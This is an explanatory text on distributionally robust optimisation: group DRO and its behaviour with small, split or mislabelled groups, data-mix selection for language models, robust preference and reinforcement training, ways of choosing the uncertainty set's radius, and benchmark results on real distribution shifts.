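A small environment's risk is hard to estimate, and taking the maximum across environments makes the problem worse. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% at each of ten hospitals, and the modeller tests it on 100 cases from each. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 15%, or about 20% with only 25 cases from each. Group DRO then gives extra weight to a hospital whose estimate is high only by chance.

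In neural networks, the error usually goes the other way, because they overfit small groups. The size adjustment from the section on mixture sets addresses this by using C/√n_g for a group with n_g cases, where C is a constant, not the third environment. Sagawa and colleagues found a large improvement on Waterbirds, but on CelebA worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. The result also depends on the value of C. On Waterbirds, 2 worked best, while 4 helped the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

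The adjustment gives small environments more influence, so it slightly worsens the problem with the third environment. If that environment has four cases, A has 8,000 and the constant is 0.2, the forecast moves from 0.55 to about 0.57.

Small groups also make it harder to choose the constant and other settings. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds images themselves, so they could split each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation set. A modeller would normally set aside part of the training data for validation, and only 5% of waterbirds there are on land. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with such a validation set.

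### Capping the weights

Capping an environment's weight relative to its share of the data reduces the influence of very small environments. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) apply the CVaR limit to topics instead of single cases. Under their method, topic CVaR, a topic's weight can be at most 1/α times its share of the training data. The algorithm finds the worst case by giving each topic its maximum weight, in descending order of loss, until the weights add up to one.

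With α = 0.2 in the running example, an environment C with 0.01% of the data can have at most 0.05% of the weight. The forecast stays at 0.25, and the worst-case risk rises only from 0.4 to 0.4006. C would need more than 10% of the data to move the forecast to 0.55. However, the set no longer protects against C alone, where the loss is 1.6.

Oren and colleagues tested how the mix of training data affects language models. They trained models on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews plus varying amounts of newswire text, then measured perplexity on new reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A little news helped, but a large amount did harm. With ordinary training, perplexity rose from 32 when the training data was all reviews to 43 when it was 90% news, even though the number of reviews was the same.

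Topic CVaR reduced the second figure by 5.5 points. It also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which resemble the Yelp reviews but were not in the training data.

Even with the cap, the method concentrated almost entirely on news when it used the plain loss, because news is harder to predict than reviews, and it did poorly on reviews. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, which is the idea behind minimax regret. They got the estimate from a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

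The results were not very sensitive to α. A poor choice raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, and at a review share of 10% every value tested gave better results than ordinary training. But training became unstable at small values, so Oren and colleagues used α = 0.2 even when reviews made up only 10% of the data. The weight on reviews could then rise only to about 50%, so the uncertainty set did not contain the target distribution, which was reviews alone. The improvement in that case is an experimental result without a theoretical guarantee.

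A softer version of the maximum also reduces the influence of a single environment. With B groups that have losses L₁, …, L_B, it replaces the largest loss with

(1/η) × log(e^(ηL₁) + … + e^(ηL_B)),

where a larger η brings the result closer to the true maximum. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, show that the two never differ by more than log(B)/η. Every environment now affects the solution. With η = 1 and all three environments in the running example, the forecast is 0.46 instead of 0.55, because B counts again. But the formula ignores the environments' sizes, so a hospital with one case has as much say as one with thousands.

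### Splitting and merging groups

Splitting an environment in two enlarges the mixture set, because the weights of the two parts can now change separately. The worst-case risk of any decision therefore stays the same or rises. Merging environments has the opposite effect. Group DRO is the same as ERM if everything is in one group, while the worst-case risk is the largest single loss in the data if every case is its own group.

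How a hospital groups its records can thus change the decision, even when the patients are the same. Suppose 1% of B's cases come from an emergency ward where z = 1.05, and the rest still have z = 0.45. The best forecast is about 0.253 if the hospital records all its cases together, but 0.55 if it lists the emergency ward separately.

Finer groups make sense when each group's share of the data could change independently of the others. Oren and colleagues tried the finest grouping, with each sentence as its own group, and perplexity on reviews rose above 80 even with α = 0.2. The worst fifth of the sentences included many garbled ones, and no real collection of text consists only of those. With ten topics as the groups, the weights could move only between recognisable kinds of text.

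Moderate over-splitting may do less damage. In a supplementary CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes unrelated to the spurious correlation, such as glasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. The experiment changed both the number of groups and the accuracy of the labels, so it does not show how much each contributed to the 7.8-point loss.

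### Wrong and missing labels

If some cases have the wrong group label, each recorded group is a mixture of the true ones. The mixture set built from the recorded groups is then smaller than the one built from the true groups, and it may leave out the environment where the model performs worst.

Suppose clerks record a fraction p of A's 8,000 cases as B, and the same fraction of B's 2,000 cases as A. At p = 10%, the recorded B contains 1,800 true B cases and 800 from A. The best forecast is still 0.25, since most cases in the recorded B are true B cases. Once p exceeds 20%, cases from A outnumber them, and the best forecast falls to 0.05, the same as ERM's. At p = 25%, this forecast's worst-case risk is 0.34 when calculated from the recorded groups, but its loss on the true environment B is 0.8. A validation set with the same labelling errors would also underestimate this loss.

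When group labels are missing, the modeller can try to infer them, as topic CVaR does from the text. Oren and colleagues assigned each sentence to one of ten topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The result was close to that of a model trained with the true labels, review or news. Reviews and news have very different vocabularies, so other corpora may be harder to separate.

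Other methods infer groups from a first model's errors. Just Train Twice (2021) briefly trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the training cases that the first got wrong. If the first classifier relies on the background of bird photographs, its errors will include many waterbirds on land. Environment inference (2021) searches for the two-way split of the training data on which a first model most clearly violates the condition behind invariant risk minimisation, then uses the two parts as training environments.

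In the running example, ERM's errors identify the environments exactly, because only the cases from B have a loss. But the record mistyped as 45 also has a high loss, so it would join B in the error group. Grouping cases by error does not separate a neglected minority from bad labels, a weakness shared by divergence balls. It also requires the first model to make errors on the minority. If that model trains for so long that it fits every case, there are no errors left to define the groups.

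Just Train Twice needs careful tuning of settings such as how long to train the first classifier and how much weight to add. Its developers tuned these settings with group labels in the validation set. Idrissi and colleagues found that tuning without such labels lowers worst-group accuracy considerably. Inferring groups reduces the number of labels a modeller needs, but a small labelled set is usually still necessary.

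### Choosing the data mix for a language model

Large language models train on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and someone has to decide how much of each to use. *DoReMi* (2023) makes this choice with group DRO, treating each source as a training environment. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on some initial mix of the sources.
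2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each source is the excess loss, meaning the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, with negative values on individual tokens (words or parts of words) set to zero. Record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
3. Discard both small models, and train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn with those average weights.

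The excess loss plays the same role as the baseline in topic CVaR. A source that is hard for both models, perhaps because its text is nearly random, has a low excess loss and gets little weight. Without the reference model, the method gave a higher worst-source perplexity than the default mix, even though it was designed to improve the worst source.

The large model minimises an ordinary average loss over a fixed mix, so it is not itself a group DRO solution. The worst-case problem is used here to find a good mix, and the only evidence for the mix is how well the large model performs.

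Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The small models had 280 million parameters and took 8% as much computation to train as the large one, which had 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with The Pile's default mix, and it reached the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its perplexity was lower on all 22 sources, including those with reduced weights. One explanation is that very easy sources need few examples and training on sources of medium difficulty helps with the others.

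The weights depended heavily on the size of the proxy model. The table compares the weights of the two largest web sources in The Pile, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, and gives the large model's average accuracy on the five tasks.

| Source of the weights | Weight on Pile-CC | Weight on OpenWebText2 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's default | 11% | 12% | 20.0% |
| 280-million-parameter proxy | 61% | 10% | 26.6% |
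| 1-billion-parameter proxy | 12% | 33% | 22.4% |

Both proxies led to a better model than the default mix did, but the improvement from the larger proxy was only about a third of that from the smaller one. Xie and colleagues suggest that group DRO trains larger proxies less well. The billion-parameter proxy had a higher perplexity than an ordinary model of the same size on all 22 sources, so group DRO failed here as a method for training a robust model.

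The reference model also affects the result. On a second collection with eight sources, Xie and colleagues started from equal weights, and a large model trained on the first round's weights was about as accurate as one trained on equal weights. They then trained a new reference model on the first round's weights and repeated the procedure. The weight on conversations rose from 10% to 22%, the weight on forums fell from 16% to 4%, and the large model did about as well as one trained on a mix that developers had tuned on the test tasks. Xie and colleagues also note that how sources are defined could change the results. Finer sources might give more control, but with very fine ones the method could put all the weight on a few of the worst examples.

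*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) found even larger differences among versions of DoReMi. It tested three sets of DoReMi weights, labelled OLMo, Proportional and Uniform, presumably after the mix each started from. The first two gave almost the same loss on five benchmarks, but the Uniform version did much worse at every scale. At the largest scale, its loss was 3.74 on a programming benchmark and 2.42 on a mathematics benchmark, while the other two had losses of about 1.2 and 1.5. Even with fifty times as much computation, the Uniform version had a higher loss on all five benchmarks than the other two had at the smallest scale. DoReMi can therefore find a useful mix without any test tasks, but a modeller who cannot compare several proxies and starting mixes can have little confidence of getting a good one.

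### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After this first stage of training, developers often adjust a language model to people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. People disagree about which response is better, so a model can do well on average but poorly for a minority.

*RLHF* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a group-robust version of DPO whose training environments are demographic groups. It minimises the largest DPO loss over mixtures of the groups, plus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to the survey, this narrowed the loss gap between the best-served and worst-served groups by 34% on a fairness benchmark, without changing the average rate at which people preferred the model's responses. A narrower gap is weaker evidence than a lower worst-group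 loss, because the gap also shrinks when the best-served group does worse. Choosing demographic categories raises the same problem as the emergency ward. Grouping by age alone can hide a poor result for older people in one country, while grouping by age, sex and country together leaves few preference pairs in each group.

In reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above that problem's average. The "group" in its name is this batch of answers, not a training environment. Panaganti and colleagues add group DRO to GRPO. For each problem, they track how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and they sort the problems into groups by their current success rate. No one has to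 label the problems, but a problem changes groups as the model improves, so the uncertainty set changes during training.

The experiments used three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with GRPO, the reweighted version gave a relative increase of 9% to 13% in the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that chance was 56.3% with GRPO and 63.7% with the reweighted version. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. They are averages over benchmarks, so they don't show whether the worst group improved.

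The method also may not protect performance on the problems the model finds hardest. The loss that sets the weights comes from GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each problem, so the bin with the highest loss need not have the most failures. Late in training, much of the weight went to bins with success rates between 60% and 90%. Training on these problems may be efficient, since the model is close to mastering them, but it gives no guarantee for a target of only the hardest problems. A second method from Panaganti and colleagues left the problem weights unchanged and varied only the number of attempts at each problem, keeping the average the same. Its gains of 9% to 11% were similar, which suggests that better use of computation may explain much of the benefit.

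There is some evidence on the effect of changing the groups. In a smaller study on MATH, a collection of competition problems, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with group DRO over class-based groups and 39.6% with the method of Panaganti and colleagues. Their method also updated the weights by a different rule, which spread the weight over about 24 groups instead of 12, so the 1.9-point gain over group DRO may come from the rule and not the groups. In preliminary runs with different numbers of difficulty bins, performance often peaked at about six, but Panaganti and colleagues do not regard this as a firm result.

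## How large should the set be?

How to calculate the radius depends on what the set is meant to protect against. The radius can shrink as data accumulate if the concern is sampling error, but it has to match the size of the shift if the concern is a real change in the distribution.

### Covering the true distribution

If a ball contains the true distribution, no decision's true expected loss can exceed its worst-case risk. The modeller can therefore choose a radius at which the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. For type-1 Wasserstein balls, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive this radius from a theorem by Fournier and Guillin. With n independent cases, d uncertain quantities and a failure probability of β, it is

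radius = [log(c₁/β) / (c₂n)]^(1/max(d, 2))

once n is large enough. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the true distribution, which must decay at an exponential rate. (The case d = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula.)

With one uncertain quantity, the radius shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. With ten, it shrinks as n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data, or about a million cases for a modeller who has 1,000.

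The rate is slow because n training points in d dimensions leave gaps about n^(−1/d) wide, and turning those points into a continuous distribution means moving mass across the gaps. Liu and colleagues note that when d is above 2, the average distance between the data and a continuous true distribution cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/d), so a better theorem would not give a faster rate.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the formula's radius in practice. Its constants are so conservative that the probability of the ball excluding the true distribution is much lower than β. The ball also does not always have to contain the true distribution for the worst-case risk to be a valid upper bound. Finally, the formula ignores the data, although a radius that adapts to the data would be more efficient. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, which estimate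 performance by resampling the data or holding parts of it out.

If the radius shrinks at a suitable rate, the worst-case risk converges to the best achievable expected loss. This requires a loss that grows at most linearly and has no upward jumps. To see how a jump can prevent convergence, suppose every outcome is 0, and the loss is 0 there but 1 at any positive value. The true expected loss is 0, but the worst-case risk is 1 at every positive radius, because the ball contains distributions with all their mass slightly above 0.

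### Why a smaller ball is enough

A ball can give a bound on the loss without containing the true distribution. For a small chi-square ball of radius ρ, the worst-case risk is the average loss plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation of the loss. The usual one-sided 95% confidence bound for an average is the sample average plus 1.645/√n times the standard deviation. The two are equal when ρ is 1.645²/(2n), or about 1.35/n.

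In the running example with 100 cases, this radius is 0.0135. The worst-case risk of the forecast 0.05 is then about 0.21, compared with an average loss of 0.16. According to the literature review by Li and colleagues, Lam (2019) showed that suitably sized divergence balls recover classical large-sample guarantees of this kind.

Covering the whole distribution would require a much larger ball. With 100 possible outcomes, the chi-square radius for 95% coverage is about 62/n, which is 46 times the radius above and makes the added margin nearly seven times as wide.

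Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) developed profile inference for Wasserstein balls. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the ball has to contain a distribution with the same optimal decision as the true distribution, but not necessarily the true distribution itself. If the task is to estimate the means of ten quantities under squared error, the optimal decision is the vector of true means, so any distribution with those means will do. Shifting every training case by the error in the sample means gives such a distribution, and its Wasserstein distance from the training data is the length of that error. If each quantity has a standard deviation of 1, this distance is about 0.1 with 1,000 cases, and quadrupling the data halves it.

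A radius of order 1/√n can also be enough for a bound on the loss. For many losses, the worst-case risk over a small Wasserstein ball is close to the average loss plus the radius times the steepness of the loss. The sampling error in the average loss is of order 1/√n, so a radius of the same order can offset it. Gao (2023) proved finite-sample guarantees that do not deteriorate with dimension.

Like the bounds for divergence balls, the bounds for these smaller balls usually require limits on the complexity of the collection of possible losses. A ball that covers the true distribution needs no such limits, because its bound holds for all losses at once.

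### A bound for a shifted target

Sampling error and real shifts can differ greatly in size. In the running example with 100 cases, B's share of the sample falls within about 8 percentage points of 20% in 95% of samples. An 8-point difference corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of about 0.03, while a target consisting only of B is 0.32 away.

Most earlier theory measured DRO either by its loss on the distribution that produced the data or by its worst-case risk over the ball. On either measure, a larger radius only worsens the guarantee, so the theory gives no reason to choose one. Li and colleagues instead bound the excess loss on a shifted target, meaning the decision's expected loss there minus the lowest achievable. For a type-1 Wasserstein ball of radius r, their bound is the sum of four terms:

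- L times the distance from the ball to the target, where L limits the steepness of the loss for every decision
- a penalty, which is the worst-case risk over the ball minus the average loss, both calculated for the decision that is best on the source distribution
- the lowest achievable loss on the source minus the lowest achievable loss on the target
- a sampling error of order 1/√n, which does not depend on r

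The ball in this bound is centred on the source distribution itself, and the theorem assumes that outcomes and losses are bounded. Increasing r raises the penalty but reduces the distance term by bringing the ball closer to the target, until the ball contains it. The corresponding bound for ERM has no penalty but uses the full distance from the source to the target.

With B alone as the target in the running example, L is 2, the full distance is 0.32 and the third term is 0.16. Leaving out sampling error, the bound for a radius up to 0.32 is

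2 × (0.32 − r) + 2r + 0.16 = 0.80,

so each increase in the penalty cancels the gain from moving closer. Above 0.32 only the penalty changes, and the bound rises to 1.16 at a radius of 0.5. The constant value of 0.80 matches the actual result, because the forecast stays at 0.05 and its loss on B is 0.8.

In other problems the penalty grows more slowly than L × r, so the bound for DRO is lower than the bound for ERM. But this does not show that DRO has a lower loss, because with unlimited data ERM also satisfies the DRO bound at every radius. ERM then chooses the decision that is best on the source. The expected loss of this decision anywhere in the ball is at most its source loss plus the penalty, and going from the ball to the target adds at most L times the distance between them. The theorem describes how the radius affects a guarantee, but showing whether DRO improves on ERM requires simulations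 or further assumptions.

### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the radius with an acceptable loss τ. It looks for the decision with the smallest k such that

expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × the Wasserstein distance from the data to Q,

for every distribution Q. The number k measures fragility, or how fast the loss can rise above τ as the target moves away from the data. The modeller gives up some performance on the training data in return for a lower k, and does not have to say how far the target might be.

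In the running example, if outcomes can lie anywhere on the real line, k is 2 for every forecast that meets the threshold, so the method does not single one out. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, an acceptable loss τ of 0.4 gives a forecast of about 0.18, with a loss of 0.26 on A and 0.54 on B. Raising τ from 0.16 to 1 moves the forecast steadily from 0.05 to 0.5, whereas the DRO forecast jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 as the radius passes 0.42.

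Wang and colleagues (2025) showed, however, that for Wasserstein models with convex objectives, the modeller can choose r and τ so that the two methods give the same solution. In this example, all the intermediate forecasts correspond to a radius of exactly 0.42, where they tie.

Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for robust satisficing, in which k replaces L and the penalty is the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest average loss on the training data. To compare the two methods fairly, they convert the same partial knowledge of a shift into a radius for distributionally robust optimisation and an acceptable loss, τ, for robust satisficing.

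If the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO uses that size as its radius. Robust satisficing sets τ to the worst-case loss of ERM's decision over the same ball. DRO has the stronger theoretical case here, because its ball is certain to contain the target distribution.

If the modeller knows the direction of the shift but guesses its size, DRO uses a ball that just reaches the guessed target, while robust satisficing sets τ to ERM's loss at that target. Robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far enough below the true size. For example, if k is half of L, a guess of at most half the true distance is low enough. When the guess is correct or too high, the theory does not show which method is better.

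Li and colleagues tested these predictions on a seller of two products with normally distributed demand. Each unit of unmet demand cost 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and each leftover unit of either product cost 1. They allowed only the mean demands to shift because an unrestricted type-1 ball would have led to the same order quantities as ERM, as in the running example.

- With the size known and 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO ordered more of product 2, which helped a great deal when demand for that product rose but could hurt when demand rose mainly for product 1.
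- With a known direction that mainly raised demand for product 2, both methods could improve on ERM when the guessed size was far too low, and robust satisficing could do better than DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing when the guess was too high.
- With a known direction that mainly raised demand for product 1, robust satisficing deteriorated quickly as the guess increased, and DRO also did worse than ERM when the guess was much too high.

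They also simulated ten stores that order stock in advance and can later transfer goods or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand shifted upwards in a known direction. Robust satisficing had the lower total cost when the guessed size was far too low. When the guess was too high and advance orders cost only 5 per unit, DRO led to so much overstocking that it did much worse than both robust satisficing and ERM. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, DRO's advance orders were smaller, and it could do better than robust satisficing.

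These experiments used simulated shifts, and the methods received correct information about each shift's size or direction. If the modeller is wrong about the direction, either method may make the decision worse.

### The same target in different sets

Different sets measure radius in different units, so a radius of 2 in one set may be less cautious than a radius of 0.3 in another. One way to compare sets is to make each just large enough to contain the same target. The table does this for the running example, with B alone as the target and outcomes allowed anywhere on the line.

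| Set | Radius needed | Best forecast | Worst-case risk | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| KL ball | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Mixture set | none | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein ball | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Type-∞ Wasserstein ball | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Every set contains the target, so every worst-case risk is an upper bound on the loss there. But the three Wasserstein balls give the same forecast as ERM, and its loss on B is twice that of the forecast from the other sets. Even when a set contains the target, the bound can still be so high that the decision is no better than ERM's.

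With the type-1 ball, the forecast stays at 0.05 because the ball contains other distributions on which 0.25 does even worse. One describes a hospital where A's readings fall by 0.32 and B's rise by 0.32. The forecast 0.25 has a loss of 1.04 there, while the forecast 0.05 has a worst-case risk of 0.80.

If the modeller can rule out readings outside the range from 0.05 to 0.45, the type-1 ball of radius 0.32 gives a forecast of 0.25, and any radius above 0.12 gives the same forecast. Without this restriction, changing the radius does not change the forecast, so the shape of the ball matters more here than its size.

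The table also shows that a high worst-case risk does not imply a cautious decision. The type-1 ball raises the reported risk of ERM's forecast from 0.16 to 0.80 but leaves the forecast unchanged, so the loss on the old mix stays the same. Only the chi-square ball is conservative in the sense used here, because its forecast raises the average loss on the old mix from 0.16 to 0.40 while halving the loss on B.

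Whether the cautious forecast is worth its higher loss on the old mix depends on how likely the shift is. Suppose the target is B alone with probability p and the old mix otherwise. The expected loss is 0.16 + 0.64p for the forecast 0.05 and 0.40 for the cautious forecast of 0.25, so the cautious forecast does better on average if p is above 37.5%. A modeller who thinks the shift much less likely might still choose it if a loss of 0.8 would be unacceptable. DRO does not use p, so a large radius can commit the modeller to the higher loss on the old mix without judging how likely the shift is.

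### Validation on unlike splits

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, so every part has about the same distribution. It can therefore be used to choose a radius for sampling error but not for a real shift. In the running example, about 20% of the cases in each large random part come from B, and ERM's forecast scores best there. A chi-square ball large enough to change the forecast would not improve the cross-validation score.

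*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* proposes using validation sets that are deliberately made different from one another. Duchi and Namkoong sort the training cases by outcome and split them into five equal groups. They train models on the pooled 80% of each group, trying many choices of divergence and radius, and score each model by its highest loss across the five held-out parts.

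In the running example, the top fifth of the outcomes is exactly environment B, so this procedure selects a radius that gives the forecast 0.25. The result depends on how well the groups match the minority. If B supplied only 10% of the data, the top fifth would be half A and half B. Its average loss would be 0.4 at both 0.05 and 0.25, so the two forecasts would have the same score.

In a simulated regression with a hidden minority of 10%, the procedure improved performance on the minority with very little loss in average performance. In another simulation, a variable G determined how the outcome depended on the inputs. Values of G near 0 were rare in training, and G was exactly 0 in the test group. The procedure balanced average and minority performance but was somewhat conservative.

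Duchi and Namkoong also tried tuning on 100 extra cases from a single subpopulation with G = 0.5. The chosen model lost little average performance and did well on the test group, even though that group was far from the extra cases. This suggests that a small sample from an unusually difficult population can be useful for tuning even when it does not match the target.

Both procedures use variation within the available data as a stand-in for future shifts, so they can show that a radius helps with differences of that kind. Real shifts seldom resemble groups sorted by outcome. Few hospitals, for example, treat only patients with the worst results. Duchi and Namkoong say that the formal guarantee covers only shifts inside the chosen ball, and that how to choose the divergence and radius remains an open question.

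### Distances between past environments

A modeller with several past environments can use the distances between them to set the radius. Suppose the ball is centred on a reference dataset, and the modeller measures its distance to each of m other hospitals. If the new hospital is effectively another random draw from the same population of hospitals, the chance that it lies further away than all of them is at most 1/(m + 1). With five hospitals, a radius equal to the largest distance therefore covers the new one with a probability of at least 5/6, or 83%, and guaranteeing 95% takes 19 hospitals.

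Measured distances are also imprecise. The gaps that slow the coverage rate in high dimensions also inflate the measured distance between samples, so two samples from identical hospitals can seem far apart. Divergences are worse, because they are infinite or at their maximum when two samples share no cases. The modeller can reduce these errors by comparing a few summaries, such as age distributions and disease rates, but will miss any change the summaries do not record.

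Like quantile risk minimisation, this method assumes that the new hospital resembles a random draw from the old population. It also ensures only that the ball contains the target, which the table shows may not improve the decision. A more direct check is to leave out each past environment in turn and measure the loss on it, though this also assumes that past shifts resemble the next one.

### Learned radii and learned sets

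A fixed radius may be too large in calm periods and too small in turbulent ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict the radius of a Wasserstein ball each day from market conditions. A second network predicts seven possible sets of stock returns, which form the centre of the ball. A larger radius makes the investor rely less on the forecast and spread money more evenly.

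To make the radius exceed the forecast error on 90% of days, the training penalises a radius that is too small nine times as heavily, per unit, as one that is too large. Another penalty discourages large radii.

Guo tested the method on 20 American stocks over 515 trading days not used in training. The learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius around the same forecasts. The portfolio with the learned radius returned slightly less per year, 26.3% against 27.5%, but lost slightly less in the worst month and on the worst days. The learned radius exceeded the forecast error on only 75.5% of days, below the 90% coverage target. Without the penalty for missing that target, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money.

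The fixed radius did about as well overall, and a smaller average radius is not a benefit in itself. These results also come from a single test on one market. Coverage here means that the radius exceeded the error in a single day's forecast, not that the ball contained the true distribution of returns. Guo suggests restoring the 90% rate by using errors on held-out data to enlarge the radius afterwards. This correction assumes future errors resemble the held-out ones, so it can fail under the shifts that call for a larger radius.

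Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, learn the shape of the set instead. They start from a generative model that produces possible outcomes for the current situation, such as demand or pedestrians' paths. The uncertainty set contains only distributions that a chosen family of generators can produce and that are close to the original model's output. They measure closeness with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that can be estimated from samples alone.

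This restriction addresses the problem in the table. In the running example, a family of generators limited to readings between 0.05 and 0.45 would exclude the distributions that kept the forecast at 0.05. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for losses of limited steepness, the change in expected loss within the set goes to zero as the radius does.

They report that, compared with decisions based on the original generator alone, the method cut regret by 60% in rare situations in an inventory problem and halved collisions in a navigation task. The modeller still has to choose the radius and the family of generators. A family trained on the old hospitals may be unable to produce the new hospital's cases at any radius. The search for the worst generator is also a non-concave problem, so the algorithm may stop short of the true worst case and underestimate the risk.

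## Which sets have helped on real distribution shifts?

Mixture sets have helped most when the modeller knows which groups matter and has training data from each. On environments absent from the training data, no uncertainty set has consistently beaten well-tuned ERM. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including that the tests measure the wrong thing.

### Image and text benchmarks

Researchers used to test domain generalisation methods on different datasets, with different networks and different amounts of tuning, which made the results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a common test called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each divided into environments. In one dataset, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one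 environment at a time for testing, trained on the others, and tried the same number of hyperparameter settings for every method.

None of the methods beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out cases from the training environments, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy. Risk extrapolation reached 65.6%, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%.

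The rule for choosing settings strongly affected results on Coloured MNIST, the digit task in which colour misleads the model. With settings chosen on the training environments, all four methods averaged about 52%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy in the test environment, IRM and risk extrapolation rose to about 67% and ERM to about 58%. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training environments, so validation there favours models that still use it. A modeller preparing for an unseen hospital has no labelled cases from it, so they cannot use the second rule.

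*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects distribution shifts from practical applications. One task is to detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals, with three used for training, a fourth for choosing settings and a fifth for testing. ERM's accuracy fell from about 93% at the training hospitals to 70% at the fifth. Group DRO reached 68% at the fifth hospital and IRM 64%, but repeated runs of the same method differed by several points, so the ranking is uncertain.

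Group DRO did much better on online comments, raising worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%. The test groups also appeared in the training data, so the mixture set contained each of them, whereas the fifth hospital might not resemble any mixture of the first three. Much of the gain may come from changing the groups' shares, since Idrissi and colleagues later found that simple balancing worked about as well on these comments.

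### TableShift

Tabular data, such as hospital records and census forms, poses different problems from images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each task trains models on some parts of a population and tests them on others. One task is to predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and the test patients arrived by different admission routes from the training patients.

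The methods included chi-square balls, CVaR, group DRO, IRM and risk extrapolation. None consistently beat the baselines, which included boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees). The best tuned tree model for each task lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy on the new population. The largest loss was in predicting whether students at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

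Some robust methods had a smaller gap between their accuracy on the old and new populations, but they were also less accurate on the old one. A small gap can therefore be misleading. For example, a model that scores 75% on the old population and 73% on the new one has a gap of 2 points, while a model that scores 80% and 74% has a gap of 6 points but is more accurate on both populations.

Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the old population and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new population. They calculated this figure across all tasks and models, so much of the variation may come from some tasks being harder than others. Differences between robust and standard methods on a single task could be too small to affect the figure but still matter to a hospital.

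The DRO methods all used a plain neural network, so comparing them with boosted trees tests the type of model as well as the uncertainty set. Boosted trees trained with a robust objective might have ranked differently.

### Did the inputs change, or the outcomes?

The same loss of accuracy can come from covariate shift or conditional shift, and different sets protect against each. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a way to divide the loss between them. The method compares the two populations on inputs that are common in both. In one version, an input with probability p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target gets a weight proportional to

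p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Suppose 30% of patients at an old hospital and 70% at a new one are over 65. The formula gives the two age groups equal weight. Suppose also that a model's error rate on younger patients is 10% at both hospitals. Its error rate on older patients is 20% at the old hospital and 30% at the new one. Accuracy then falls in three steps.

| Age distribution | Outcomes | Error rate |
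|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | Old hospital | 13% |
| Shared | Old hospital | 15% |
| Shared | New hospital | 20% |
| New hospital | New hospital | 24% |

Changing the ages adds 2 points in the first step and 4 in the last, so covariate shift accounts for 6 of the 11 points. The middle step changes only the outcomes and adds the other 5, which are due to conditional shift.

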